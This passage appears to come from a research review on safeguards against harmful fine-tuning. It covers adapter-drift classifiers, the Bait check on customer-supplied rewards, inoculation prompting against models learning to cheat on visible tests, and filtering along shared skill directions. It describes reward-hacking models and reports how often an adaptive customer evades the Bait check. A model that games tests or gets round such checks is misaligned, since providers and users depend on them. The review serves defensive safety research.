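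The separation of healthy from harmful adapters is harder to interpret. All the healthy adapters were trained by imitation, and nobody trained a DPO adapter on the original preferences. The classifier could therefore have learned to tell imitation from DPO, which produce very different updates in the reasoning experiments by Nikolich and colleagues. When Paul applied a classifier trained on DPO adapters to steering-derived adapters, it rated every steering-derived adapter healthier than every DPO adapter. The steering-derived adapters produced incoherent text, so this result may reflect a failed way of making them more than it reflects steering in general.

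The classifier's estimated probability that an adapter had drifted from healthy training had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. Almost all the estimates were near 0 or 1. If every harmful adapter complied more often than every healthy one, a score that perfectly separated 10 healthy adapters from 14 harmful ones, but ordered them at random within each group, would have an expected correlation of 0.73. The correlation of 0.72 is therefore no evidence that the classifier can rank adapters within a group.

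The link also depended on the objective. Harmful compliance averaged 11% for healthy adapters, 27% for reversed harmlessness and 15% for reversed helpfulness. Longer training almost always increased compliance among the reversed-harmlessness adapters, but there was no clear trend among the reversed-helpfulness adapters. This makes sense because a test of harmful compliance doesn't measure whether a model has become unhelpful. Detecting that an adapter has drifted therefore doesn't establish that it is dangerous.

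Most of these measurements can't detect a reversal either. Reversing an adapter leaves all its singular values unchanged, and a singular value decomposition determines each output direction only up to sign. Paul also ran a principal component analysis on the full weights, which keeps the sign, and the two DPO objectives fell at opposite ends of the leading component. But the analysis measures positions relative to the average adapter, so any two groups it separates will fall on opposite sides. A direct test would compare DPO on the original preferences with DPO on the same preferences reversed.

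### Checking the sign of a reward

Some companies let customers supply the reward for reinforcement learning, which means that a customer can reward harmful answers. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, check such rewards without looking at weights at all. The provider mixes a few deliberately harmful answers, written by a separate model, with the answers of the model under training. It sends them all to the customer's reward function and computes

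δ = average reward of the planted answers - average reward of the model's answers

If δ is zero or positive, the provider treats the reward as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in that group. The provider never trains on the planted answers.

In the main test, a fifth of the tasks were harmful requests with harmful rewards, and the rest came from a harmless number game. Without a defense, a harmfulness score rose from 6.8 to 28.6. With Bait it stayed at 6.8, and accuracy on the game was 95.7%, compared with 91.9% without Bait. On two harder harmless tasks, Bait lowered harmfulness from about 60 to 14.5 and 22.0, with large differences between runs. It also reduced task accuracy by about one point. Bait added 4% to training time and 47% to memory use.

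Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups with harmful rewards. When Huang and colleagues simulated a customer who knew about the defense, Bait missed up to about 30%, but the model didn't become significantly more harmful.

False alarms were much more common, reaching 75% of harmless groups early in training before falling. Most did no damage, because the model fails nearly every task at the start. All the answers in a group then get a reward of zero, so δ is zero and reversing the zeros has no effect. Treating only positive values of δ as alarms would remove these false alarms without affecting training.

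A false alarm does hurt training when the rewards vary. Suppose one of 6 planted answers solves a harmless task and one of the model's 18 answers does too. The planted average is 0.17 and the model's is 0.06, so the defense reverses the rewards and penalizes the model's only correct answer. The small accuracy losses suggest that this was rare or quickly corrected, but it could matter more on tasks where the planted answers are unusually good. Skipping flagged groups instead of reversing their rewards would do less damage after a false alarm, but it would no longer actively train the model away from harm.

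### Training with the trait already switched on

Pushing a model toward a bad trait during training can leave it with less of that trait afterward. *Inoculation Prompting* does this by including an instruction in each training prompt that requests the unwanted behavior, then removing the instruction when people use the model. Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on persona vectors, adds the trait's vector to the model's activations only during training.

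A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a model cheats with log-odds of -3, or 5% of the time, and every training example contains cheating. Training continues until the model cheats 95% of the time, which takes log-odds of 2.94. Without an added instruction, the weights have to supply the full increase of 5.94, and the model still cheats 95% of the time after training. If an instruction adds 5 to the log-odds during training, the weights have to supply only 0.94. When the instruction is removed, the log-odds fall to -2.06 and the model cheats 11% of the time.

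The reported results are broadly consistent with this. The team trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on programs that cheated to pass a visible test. When training used either of two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxicity and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. Prompts that brought out more of the bad behavior before training usually protected better against learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the relationship could be measured.

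The protection can be fragile, though. For sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Longer training seemed to weaken the protection in some settings. The developer also has to know in advance which behavior to request.

In two of six models, inoculation lowered the rate of the unwanted behavior but made the model more likely to show it on request. Qwen 2.5 7B cheated more when told to cheat, and complied more often with other harmful requests. Under the simple calculation, an inoculated model should never cheat more on request than an ordinary one trained on the same data, so training probably also strengthened the response to the instruction itself. The team suggests adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

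### False alarms and shared directions

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful updates are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 uploaded adapters are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 9 harmful adapters and about 50 harmless ones. That may be good enough for choosing which adapters to test further, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting customers' work automatically.

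Overlap between wanted and unwanted skills is a more basic problem because better measurement won't remove it. Let u be the unit vector in the direction that most improves a useful skill, h the unit vector in the direction that most increases an unwanted one, and ρ their cosine similarity. If an update moves the model by u, a defense that removes the update's component along h leaves u - ρh, which keeps a fraction 1 - ρ² of the useful gain. A one-sided filter would remove that component only when it points toward more of the unwanted skill.

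| Cosine ρ | Useful gain kept, projection | Useful gain kept, one-sided filter |
|---|---|---|
| -0.7 | 51% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19% |

When ρ is negative, useful training also reduces the unwanted skill. In the first row, the projection removes that reduction and half the gain, while the one-sided filter keeps both in full. When ρ is positive, knowing the sign doesn't help, because the same movement produces both skills.

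The quiz from the first section is the limiting case, with ρ = 1, so a filter that blocked every gain in the ability to sabotage the quiz would also block all learning.
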